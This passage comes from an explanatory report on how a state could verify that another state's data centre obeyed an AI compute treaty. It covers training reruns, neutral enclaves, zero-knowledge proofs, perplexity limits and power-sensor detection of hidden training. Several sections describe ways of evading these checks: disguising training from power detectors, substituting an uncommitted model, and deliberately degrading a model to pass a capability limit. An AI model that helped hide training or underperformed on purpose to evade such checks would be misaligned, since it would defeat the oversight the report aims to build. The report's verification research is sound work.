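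Amodo's H200 pilot is meant to combine some of these pieces. For the recomputation, it uses DiFR, a statistical method for checking inference that allows for rounding differences. When Amodo described the pilot in summer 2026, it was still building the system and had no results to report.

### When the data arise during the run

All this works best when B can fix its data in advance, which it cannot do in online reinforcement learning. There, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The improved model then writes the next answers. Much of the training of current reasoning models works this way.

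B cannot commit at the start to answers that do not exist yet. Shavit leaves this case open, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not cover it. B could invent or select answers that push the weights wherever it wants, then present the result as ordinary reinforcement learning.

A partial remedy would be for B to commit in stages, hashing each batch of answers and grades before training on it and recording which weights and seed produced the answers. A checker could then rerun the answering as well as the training. Exact inference would help a lot, because the checker could use it to confirm that the recorded model and seed produced those exact words. B would still be free to choose the problems, the seeds and the grading program, so the rules would have to fix those in advance too. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme against a determined forger.

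The recheck would also fail if the model used outside tools during training. If the model searched the web in May, the checker could not expect the same search to return the same pages in September. B could save everything the tools returned, but the checker would have to trust that B's saved copies were genuine.

### A data centre that neither side controls alone

A would get B's model if it did the checking at home, and it would not believe the result if B did the checking. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose using a neutral data centre, preferably in a country close to neither side. Both states would inspect the building, computers and software and keep monitoring them afterwards, and normally nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed.

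B would bring its encrypted records there. An agreed program would check the hashes, rerun the chosen segments and test the results against the treaty's rules, while confidential computing kept the records hidden. A can also keep parts of its tests secret, which matters if a test contains dangerous knowledge or if B could prepare for it.

Most of the "neutral experts" would therefore be software. Harack and colleagues would use people mainly when the automatic checks give an unclear answer or A challenges a particular file. People can notice things the software wasn't programmed to look for, but their memories can't be wiped afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor send out only a yes or no for each question, perhaps with a signal as simple as a flag visible from outside the building. Assessors might then have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company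 for several years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues concede would usually be unworkable.

The host country could still seize the building. Harack and colleagues suggest using several centres in different countries for important checks, though that would give spies more places to attack. The centre would also need hardware that can reproduce B's training. If B uses unusual chips of its own design, it would probably have to supply them, and A would then be relying on B's chips to judge B. Cutting the centre off from all networks would make it safer but harder for the two sides to monitor.

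Nobody has built such a centre, but there have been small trials of the kind of computing it would need. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes one, a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Each side published a made-up version of its material so that a researcher could write the evaluation code. Both sides read and approved the code, and an enclave on an Nvidia H100 then ran it on the real files and released only the results.

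For the "real" files, however, the pilot used the old, public GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the code took 71 seconds, and most of the remaining time went on agreeing what to run. The pilot therefore mostly tested the approval procedure, with nothing secret at risk. Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster of enclaves, the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model.

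A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The trial kept the weights hidden from the testers, and the questions and answers hidden from Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, note that the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud. That may be fine for a company and its evaluators, but in a dispute between states it would be like checking B's records at Northgate. The trial also tested a finished model, and rerunning its training would have needed far more computing and access to far more of Google's secrets.

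In *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), one of the designers of the neutral centre argues that existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models and could be used at scale today. He would not rely on them for state secrets if a country like the United States or China were trying hard to break in. B could reasonably accept an enclave for the declared run and refuse one for the defence ministry's work.

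### Keeping the records until someone asks

The checks are possible only if B still has the data. For the declared run, each checkpoint must include the optimiser state, the extra information that training software keeps about recent adjustments to each weight. At a typical 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint would take up 120 gigabytes, and 10,000 of them would take up 1.2 petabytes. The training data would add perhaps 40 terabytes. At the price used in the network-tap estimate, the hard drives would cost roughly €20,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of the run.

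Secrecy is a bigger problem than cost, because a thief who got into the archive could take the data, the methods and the model from every stage of training at once. B would have to guard the archive for as long as A might bring an accusation. For inference, B would also have to keep customers' questions and the defence ministry's traffic, which it may have promised to delete. B can at least keep the archive at home, encrypted and disconnected from any network.

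Delaying a check can help B protect its secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that the parties can choose how long after an activity to check it, and a military plan may be much less sensitive after a year. But a longer delay also gives a guilty B more time to use a forbidden model before anyone finds out. The rules would have to specify how long B must keep its records and what happens if any are missing. Otherwise, B could wait until it was allowed to delete them.

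### What DeepSeek's referees could check

Experts have publicly reviewed a disputed training run once, though without a training transcript. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms prohibit. That September, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model after review by eight outside experts, along with their reports and DeepSeek's replies.

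When the referees asked about the training data, DeepSeek added detail. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and said that the base model under R1 had trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. This plausibly explains how traces of OpenAI's output could turn up in an innocent developer's model, but the explanation would look much the same if DeepSeek were hiding something.

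DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training data, so the referees could test the model and judge whether the method made sense, but could not rerun any of the training. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s reporters that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. He thought DeepSeek probably had no need to, since other groups had obtained good results with similar methods. This evidence supports DeepSeek's innocence by showing that it could have built R1 without OpenAI's examples, but does not prove that it did.

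The referees also could not establish how much computing DeepSeek had used. The paper reports that turning the base model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s in the standard 16-bit format. At half of that speed, this comes to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 for post-training. At 15% of peak speed, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, it would be about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, within the limit. The referees never had the records needed to tell which estimate is closer, and they had no way to look for runs that DeepSeek did not report.

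## Cryptographic proofs about a model or a workload

To have its records rechecked in a neutral data centre, B has to trust the building, the enclaves and the staff. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. It lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Because the proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted machine, B could compute it at home on its own chips, and any government could check it on an ordinary computer. But the statement that would best support B's account of its declared run still takes far too much computation to prove, and the statements that take less do little to answer A's accusation.

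### Two boxes and a scale

Suppose B has two sealed boxes and wants to prove that they weigh the same without revealing the weight. Both sides know that neither box weighs more than 100 kilograms. They have one scale, which shows the total weight of whatever is on it.

1. B privately fills two sacks with sand, each with enough to bring a box up to 100 kilograms. If the boxes weigh 37 kilograms each, each sack weighs 63.
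2. A tosses a coin to decide which sack goes with which box.
3. A weighs each box together with its sack, and never separately.

An honest B always gets two readings of 100. If the boxes weigh 37 and 40 kilograms, B can prepare sacks of 63 and 60, but half the time the coin pairs them wrongly and the scale reads 97 and 103. With fresh sacks and a fresh toss each time, a lying B passes five rounds with probability 1/32, or about 3%.

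The procedure has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts it. (This has nothing to do with whether B's declaration of its data centres is complete.)
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier accepts it only with a small probability, whatever the prover does. Here that probability halves with every round.
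- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The test is whether the verifier could have written out the whole exchange without the prover's help. A could, because an honest B always produces the readings 100 and 100.

### The precedent in nuclear disarmament

The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these proofs in the 1980s. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe work since 2012 on applying them to nuclear warheads. If states agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that each item they are shown is a real warhead, but the state that owns it will not let them study the design.

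The older solution is an information barrier. Electronics measure the warhead, keep the measurements hidden and show inspectors only the result, for instance as a green or red light. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) warns that these systems are at risk of tampering and snooping. The owner has to worry that the device stores or leaks the measurements, and the inspectors have to worry that the owner has rigged the light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) adds that the barriers make inspections much more complex and are hard to certify. An enclave that outputs only "match" or "no match" is an information barrier for AI, and it raises the same worries.

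Their alternative works much like the boxes and sacks. The host puts a reference warhead and the item under test in front of a beam of neutrons. An array of detectors stands behind each, and neutrons leave bubbles in the detectors as they pass through. An ordinary exposure would produce an image of the warhead's insides, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that image. The detectors start with fewer bubbles where the reference warhead lets more neutrons through. If the item matches the reference, every detector should end up with about the same count, and the inspectors see a blank picture.

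The inspectors choose at random which loaded array goes behind which object, so a host with a fake object risks being caught if it loads one array to match the fake. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, about the same as with the boxes.

Two years after the proposal, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) showed experimentally that non-electronic bubble detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented another method that can also identify which isotopes an object contains. It protects the measurements with a physical version of a hash. No arms control treaty appears to use either method yet.

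This comparison proves only that the objects are alike, so two identical dummies supplied by the host would pass. The inspectors therefore need some independent reason to think the reference is genuine, such as having picked it themselves from a missile on active duty. B would face a similar question about whether any model it put forward was genuine.

### Turning a computation into a proof

An AI model is a file, so B can prove claims about it with mathematics instead of neutron measurements. B can write the computation it wants to prove as a very long list of equations that link the inputs, the weights, every intermediate number and the result. Checking each equation directly would reveal the weights and take about as long as the computation itself.

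Proof systems avoid this by packing the numbers into polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. For example, 3x + 5 and 7x + 1 are equal only at x = 1. B commits to its polynomials, A picks a random point from a range of numbers up to 77 digits long, and B shows that the equations hold there. If the equations are false, they will almost certainly fail at that point. B also masks the values it reveals so that A learns nothing about the underlying numbers from them.

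The method takes a lot of computing power because B has to reprocess every intermediate number of the original computation in a form of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers rather than the decimals that models use, and they need extra techniques to handle functions such as exponentials.

B could prove that a model came from a declared procedure and dataset, or that a model it has committed to has some stated property.

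### Proving how a model came about

A proof of training would be close to ideal for B's declared run. B could show that it produced its weights by starting from random numbers and running the declared procedure on 10 trillion committed tokens. This would establish the size of the run without revealing the data or the weights to A.

Early work achieved this only for very simple models. The best-known system for deep networks is Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and two colleagues published in 2024. It proves training one step at a time, where a step is one adjustment of all the weights. Proofs of every step would normally add up to an enormous file. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that Kaizen avoids this by making each step's proof also show that the previous proof is valid, so checking the last proof verifies the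 whole chain.

The final proof is therefore small and quick to check, but very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove each training step on an image network with 10 million weights. The proof is 1.6 megabytes and takes 0.13 seconds to check. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and B's declared model is a thousand times larger than that network.

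Kaizen's figure may overstate the problem. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a network of about the same size, though *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for the same system. The zkDL system is designed for graphics chips and compresses the proof across layers and training steps. The comparison is slightly unfair to Kaizen because its figure is for an image network, which applies each weight at many places in a picture and so does more arithmetic per weight.

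Even zkDL would be far too slow for B. Each of its training steps used 64 examples, so by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per example, a step took about 4 × 10^9 FLOP. If one chip can prove that much computation per second, and proving time grows in proportion to FLOP, all 20,000 chips at Northgate would need about 250 years to prove the declared run. The same chips could do the training itself in 17 hours at half of peak speed. This is only a rough extrapolation from a tiny network, but even if proving were a hundred times faster, it would still take all the chips two and a half years.

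For now, rerunning a random sample of segments is vastly cheaper, though B has to expose its records to whatever does the rerunning.

### Proving something about a finished model

The zkLLMPoT protocol, published in October 2026, avoids this cost by leaving the training out. The last three letters stand for "proof of training", which is misleading, because it proves only how well a finished model does on a test. It has three stages:

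1. **Commit.** The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer fixes the equations for its type of model and commits to the weights.
2. **Challenge.** Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them.
3. **Prove.** The developer runs the model on the texts and commits to the score and the intermediate numbers. It then proves, from the last layer back to the first, that each layer's output follows from its input. The auditor checks that the layers join up and that the score is in the acceptable range.

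Liang and colleagues calculate that a developer has roughly a 1 in 10^38 chance of passing off a false score for the committed weights. For one text of 512 tokens, about a page, they put the proving time at 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes a little over two minutes per billion, but the developer has to do it only once per model. Committing to B's 10-billion-weight model would take less than 25 minutes, and a single chip could prove the model's results on a thousand pages in about a day and a half.

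These times are estimates for the main operations inside a model. Liang and colleagues measured each operation separately on an A100 chip, using synthetic data, and added up the results. They have not reported timing a complete proof on a real model. Proofs for longer texts would also take disproportionately longer, because the time for the slowest part grows with the square of the text's length.

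The protocol assumes that the auditor reports the result honestly, which B could not expect of A. But the proof for the smaller models is a file of only about 20 megabytes. If the parties publish the commitment before the texts, any other state can check the proof for itself. B would still have to reveal the model's architecture (the number and type of its layers), which may be a trade secret.

B could use similar proofs for part of Northgate's workload. Systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT prove that a committed model gave a particular answer. If a verifier picked a hash from the network tap's log, B might reply with a proof without revealing the customer's question. B could not do this for every answer, because a chip that generates 512 tokens in a quarter of a second, at 2,000 tokens a second, might need two minutes to prove them. But one chip could answer 3,200 random challenges, at 131 seconds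 each, in less than five days.

Two problems would need solving first. The zkLLMPoT protocol hides the weights but not the text, which the auditor supplies, so B would need a version that hides both. The proof also uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, and this copy might not give exactly the answer the customer received.

A proven test score is a weak defence against A's accusation. The treaty limits FLOP, and a score does not determine how many FLOP went into a model, because better methods can reach the same score with less computing.

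### If the limit were on perplexity

Such proofs would fit better if the limit applied to a model's score. OpenAI's leaders suggested something like this for AI developers in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step up would require safeguards first.

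Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n) / n

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. A lower log-perplexity is better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that.

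Log-perplexity is the default measure in zkLLMPoT, so B could commit to a model and prove that its score was above the limit. B might be able to do this without revealing the exact score, which is worth hiding. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

The rules would have to specify how to compare developers who split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to −180 for both. If one model splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their scores are 0.72 and 0.60, and a limit of 0.68 would forbid only the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, argues that such a difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Boaz Barak, who helped design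 the warhead protocol, and Yo Shavit, who proposed the logging firmware, were among those who quickly replied that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. In the example above, dividing by characters instead of tokens would give both models a score of 0.18.

The result also depends on the choice of text. OpenAI used a private sample of its own code, which other developers could not use for comparison. If A chose the texts, it could pick very predictable ones and make a lawful model appear to break the limit. Drawing the texts at random from an agreed collection would be fairer.

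The harder problem is that B now wants a bad score. Liang and colleagues designed their protocol to stop developers from exaggerating what a model can do. The order of its stages works well for that, but doesn't stop B from making its model worse before committing to it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would soon notice that, but subtler tricks probably exist. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities its developer has hidden. They still favour the proposal, with a reasonable third party judging compliance. But that kind of audit would reveal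 most of what B's proof was supposed to keep secret.

The same difficulty would affect any limit on a model's capability, because it is usually easy to make a model perform worse. These proofs are better suited to minimum standards, such as refusing a certain share of dangerous requests, because the developer then wants a good score and the auditor's surprise test makes cheating harder.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published its own figures in December but objected to using the measure alone as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity is measured on the model after its main training run and before reinforcement learning.

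There is decent evidence that this omission is large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same log-perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

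Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is also a problem for verification. A developer at the perplexity limit would shift its effort to reinforcement learning, whose data do not exist in advance and which neutral experts would find hardest to recheck. B might prove that its base model was lawful, and A could accept the proof but remain just as worried about what B had done with the model since.

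### The model B does not commit

Suppose state A accuses state B of training a second model. If B is guilty, it would commit to the first model, give a valid proof of that model's score, and keep the second on a disk. If the rule limits perplexity, B could also commit to an early checkpoint of the forbidden model, saved before its score crossed the limit, and give an equally valid proof.

The treaty could make substitution harder by tying the commitment to something B cannot choose later. For instance, if the chips had logged hashes of the weights they ran, the rules could require B to show that the committed model matched those hashes. B could not then pass off a weaker model as one that had run on those chips.

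B could also commit to the activity logs of all 20,000 chips and prove that no training run in them was over the limit, without revealing what the defence ministry was doing. Nobody appears to have built a proof on that scale. Such a proof would still verify if B had left 770 chips out of the logs or invented inference jobs for them.

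## Power measurements and accounting for every chip

If B had left 770 chips out of its logs, those chips would still have drawn electricity. A sensor on the power supply could show that they were busy, and perhaps that they were training, without reading their data. If the verifier had installed such sensors at Northgate before April, B could use the readings to support its claim that the known chips did no other forbidden training.

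### How training differs from inference

Inference uses only a forward pass, in which the model turns its input into predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and ends each step with an optimiser update, which adjusts the weights. Training on a token therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

That ratio is not enough to identify training, because a chip doing inference can use just as much energy by processing more tokens. The pattern of power use over time is more useful. During the update, a chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update distinguishes training most clearly.

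A large run's power use also has a rhythm, because all its chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which power falls by about 30% during each exchange. Inspectors can look for the dip with a sensor on a single chip, or for the rhythm with a meter on the building's power supply.

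### How well sensors recognise training

The cheapest sensors are those already inside the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of the readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their 1,404 runs on nine types of chip covered ordinary training, inference, and other work such as physics simulations and video processing. A classifier that learned from labelled examples told training from everything else 98.2% of the time.

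They then spent five rounds trying to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. Against a type of disguise missing from its examples, the classifier's accuracy averaged about 92%, but was only 43–87% for the hardest group. When the disguised training used several chips at once, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging for a case like Northgate, where A alleges a run on hundreds of chips, though these tests used at most eight.

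Software under B's control reports these readings, so B could send false ones or replay old ones from a lawful job. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200. The probe belongs to the verifier and measures the current from the cable's magnetic field. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

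They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested a classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. With that slowdown, a guilty B would have needed between about 1,100 and 2,500 chips for the whole quarter instead of 770, which would have made the run harder to hide in other ways.

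### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

B claims that its chips did only what it declared, and a sensor can test that more directly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that inspectors record the signature of each permitted job on the operator's own chips and later look for departures from it. The inspectors then don't need to guess how a cheat might disguise training.

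Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. He recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours while it sat idle, ran inference, trained a small model or did other work. He trained the detector only on the idle and inference recordings. It scored how unusual each five-second stretch looked and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive stretches scored too high.

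On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are excellent for a single chip running one small model, but nobody adapted the disguises to beat this detector. The scores for lawful and hidden work also overlapped slightly. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

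The detector depends heavily on the recordings it learns from, and Kimpson distinguishes two ways they can go wrong. A "loud" failure causes alarms during lawful work. When he left idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. This would be a nuisance for B, but everyone would know something was wrong.

A "silent" failure causes the detector to miss training without raising any extra alarms. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the detector what declared work looks like and another to set the threshold for how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. If the second set contains something the first lacks, the threshold can end up too high. In one version of the test, only the second set included idle periods, and the detector missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. Training during the recordings can have the same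 effect, so inspectors would have to make sure that B did no training while the recordings were made.

B therefore can't rely on a lack of alarms to prove its innocence. If an honest mistake in March had made the detector fail silently, three months of clean readings would be very weak evidence. Inspectors can check for this kind of failure by occasionally running a known training job to see whether the detector flags it. The working detector flagged 100% of such training, while the faulty one flagged only 0.17%. This test can miss smaller faults, because a detector that no longer catches hidden training may still flag obvious training.

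B also needs the readings to exist in September. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per reading, the raw data from all Northgate's chips would take up about 63 petabytes for the quarter. Keeping only the 25 numbers that his detector calculates from each stretch would reduce this to about 16 terabytes, but then nobody could later apply a better detector that needed different numbers.

### What false alarms would do to an innocent state

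One alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable on one chip. As a crude illustration, the same rate across Northgate's 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 alarms a day and 5 million over the quarter, even if B were innocent. No inspectorate could investigate each one.

The true rate could be very different, because one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If false alarms occur at random, seeing one in 8.8 hours is reasonably compatible with rates from about one every 170 hours to one every two hours. For 10,000 chips, that is about 1,400 to 130,000 alarms a day.

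Even this range comes mostly from idle chips. The test included 8.35 hours of idling, when the alarm occurred, and only 28.5 minutes of declared inference. No alarms occurred during inference, but the period was so short that Kimpson calculates the rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, which would mean 1.5 million alarms a day on 10,000 busy chips.

Results also depend on the chip and the day. A detector that Kimpson built from a smaller set of recordings, covering about four minutes of inference, flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Recording over several days largely solved this problem. B would face a similar problem whenever it updated its chatbot, since the power use of even lawful new software might not match the old recordings.

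Pooling results from many chips would quickly give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. If inspectors watched 1,000 chips doing known, lawful work for a day, they would collect 24,000 chip-hours of data. At one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, they would see about 2,700 alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% if the alarms were independent.

Pooling would also let an arbiter check whether more chips than usual are being flagged, instead of judging each chip separately. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3.06% of the readings that don't come from training. If that rate held at Northgate, an innocent B would have about 612 of its 20,000 chips flagged at any moment. If the 770 chips in A's accusation really were training without a disguise, the total would be about 1,350. Chance would rarely move the innocent figure by more than 50, so the arbiter could easily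 tell the two cases apart.

This works only if the arbiter knows the normal rate of false alarms at Northgate. If B were innocent but had installed new software that raised that rate to 6.8%, about 1,350 of its chips would also be flagged. Pooling removes the effect of random errors but not of errors that many chips share. Many ordinary events affect thousands of chips at once, including hot weather and a change in what users ask.

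### Combining evidence over time

An arbiter can also pool readings from a single meter over time. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this for a meter on a whole building's power supply. They divided each day into 288 five-minute windows and set their detector so that a window with no training had a 1% chance of being flagged as training. Treating every flagged window as an accusation would have produced about three false alarms a day for a building where no training took place.

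They combined the windows as follows. For each one they calculated p, the chance that an innocent window would look at least as suspicious. They then turned p into a score:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A very suspicious window with p = 0.01 scores 5, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 scores about 0.7. The test multiplies all the scores and raises an alarm if the product ever exceeds 1,000. The average score of an innocent window is 1, since the integral of 1/(2√p) from 0 to 1 is 1. An innocent building therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

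In 2,000 simulated days at an innocent building, the test raised three false alarms. The researchers also tried it against the two most effective disguises they found. It caught every run using the first disguise within six hours, and 87% of runs using the second within a day. In a small-scale experiment, a model trained with the second disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

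B might welcome a test like this, because it limits the chance of a false accusation over a whole quarter and needs only a modest meter, one that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary electricity bill would not be detailed enough. But the guarantee holds only if a false alarm in one window doesn't make one in the next more likely, and faults in a real building could easily last for days. Kimpson and colleagues also had no measurements from a real data centre to check their simulation against.

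Lawful work can produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a large batch of inference jobs, which may repeat the same calculation and data transfer on many chips at the same time. A chip's power controls can also cause a regular oscillation. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to protect the grid could erase the rhythm, in which case the verifier would have to put its meter between that equipment and the chips.

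B's approved training run would have set off the detector too. To show that this was the only run, or that any others were small enough to be lawful, B has to account for how much computing the chips in the building did.

### Adding up the work

The margin of error, already only 1.3% for Northgate's quarter, shrinks as the total grows. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. Over a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the chips do:

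100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

If 1% of the country's computing remains unexplained, the gap is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirteen times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. To rule out a single forbidden run, the country would have to explain all but 0.08% of its computing. Weekly accounting wouldn't solve this, because the country could spread a run over many weeks, using a little of each week's gap.

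Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounts with outside sensors:

- Count the hours that each chip was active, and compare them with the hours that the declared work would have needed if B had run it efficiently.
- Estimate the number of operations from the power used, and compare it with the number in the declared work.
- Compare each chip's readings with the signature of its declared job, and accept only the hours that match.

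Counting active hours is simple, but it penalises an honest operator for being inefficient. A chip may run at under 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the job and the software. If Northgate was active all quarter and its software ran 10% slower than the verifier assumed, over 4 million chip-hours would be unexplained, enough for seven training runs at the treaty limit. B might have had a good reason to accept the lower speed, such as answering users more quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a speed operators can reach in practice, and help B to reach it. That could mean giving B some of its rivals' technology.

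Estimating the number of operations from power use is very imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an A100 chip uses between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format and also on the numbers themselves. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used a common 16-bit format, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 picojoules. Even then, the same energy could power about twice as many operations at the bottom of the range as at the top.

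They worked out how much hidden work this uncertainty could conceal. Let u be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work used. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can be no more than:

(1.09u + 0.13) / 0.51

Here 1.09 is the width of the range for declared work, 0.13 allows for uncertainty about the power a chip uses when it isn't computing, and 0.51 is the least energy a hidden operation is assumed to use. The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time. It might use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast, so this second limit is 2(1 − u). The two limits meet at u = 0.42, the worst case, where they allow hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

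The hidden work that a power meter can't rule out could therefore exceed what the chip could do in the whole period at its declared format's top speed. This is a cautious upper limit, and a real cheat might not reach it. But the researchers produced two runs that used the same energy even when one included extra work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can make favourable assumptions about what kind of work is hidden and how much power the chip uses for other things. No deployable method yet lets a verifier learn the clock speed without trusting the chip. If 5.9% applied to Northgate's H100s, it would still leave room for about 9 × 10^24 operations in the quarter, nine times the limit of 10^24.

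Matching signatures looks more promising for B because it doesn't require anyone to convert energy into operations. In Kimpson's test, false alarms covered no more than about 0.1% of the idle time. If the same were true of all Northgate's work, the unexplained hours would allow only about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the limit. It is unknown whether the rate would be as low for busy chips. The method also depends on the matching hours having contained the declared work and nothing else. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to do a declared job in fewer hours while preserving its signature.

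Power readings are probably most useful for checking other evidence. They could confirm that chips B reported as idle were idle, or reveal a busy chip missing from the logs. Reruns and network taps could then check what the busy chips were doing.

### Work that does not fit the categories

These methods work best when an arbiter can say clearly what counts as training. Reinforcement learning makes that difficult, because the model may spend most of its time writing answers, which is inference, and only a little learning from them. In power measurements, a lawful run of this kind could look much like a chatbot with occasional bursts of training. Baker and colleagues think the distinction between training and inference is too coarse for most rules, especially as developers train on more text written by models.

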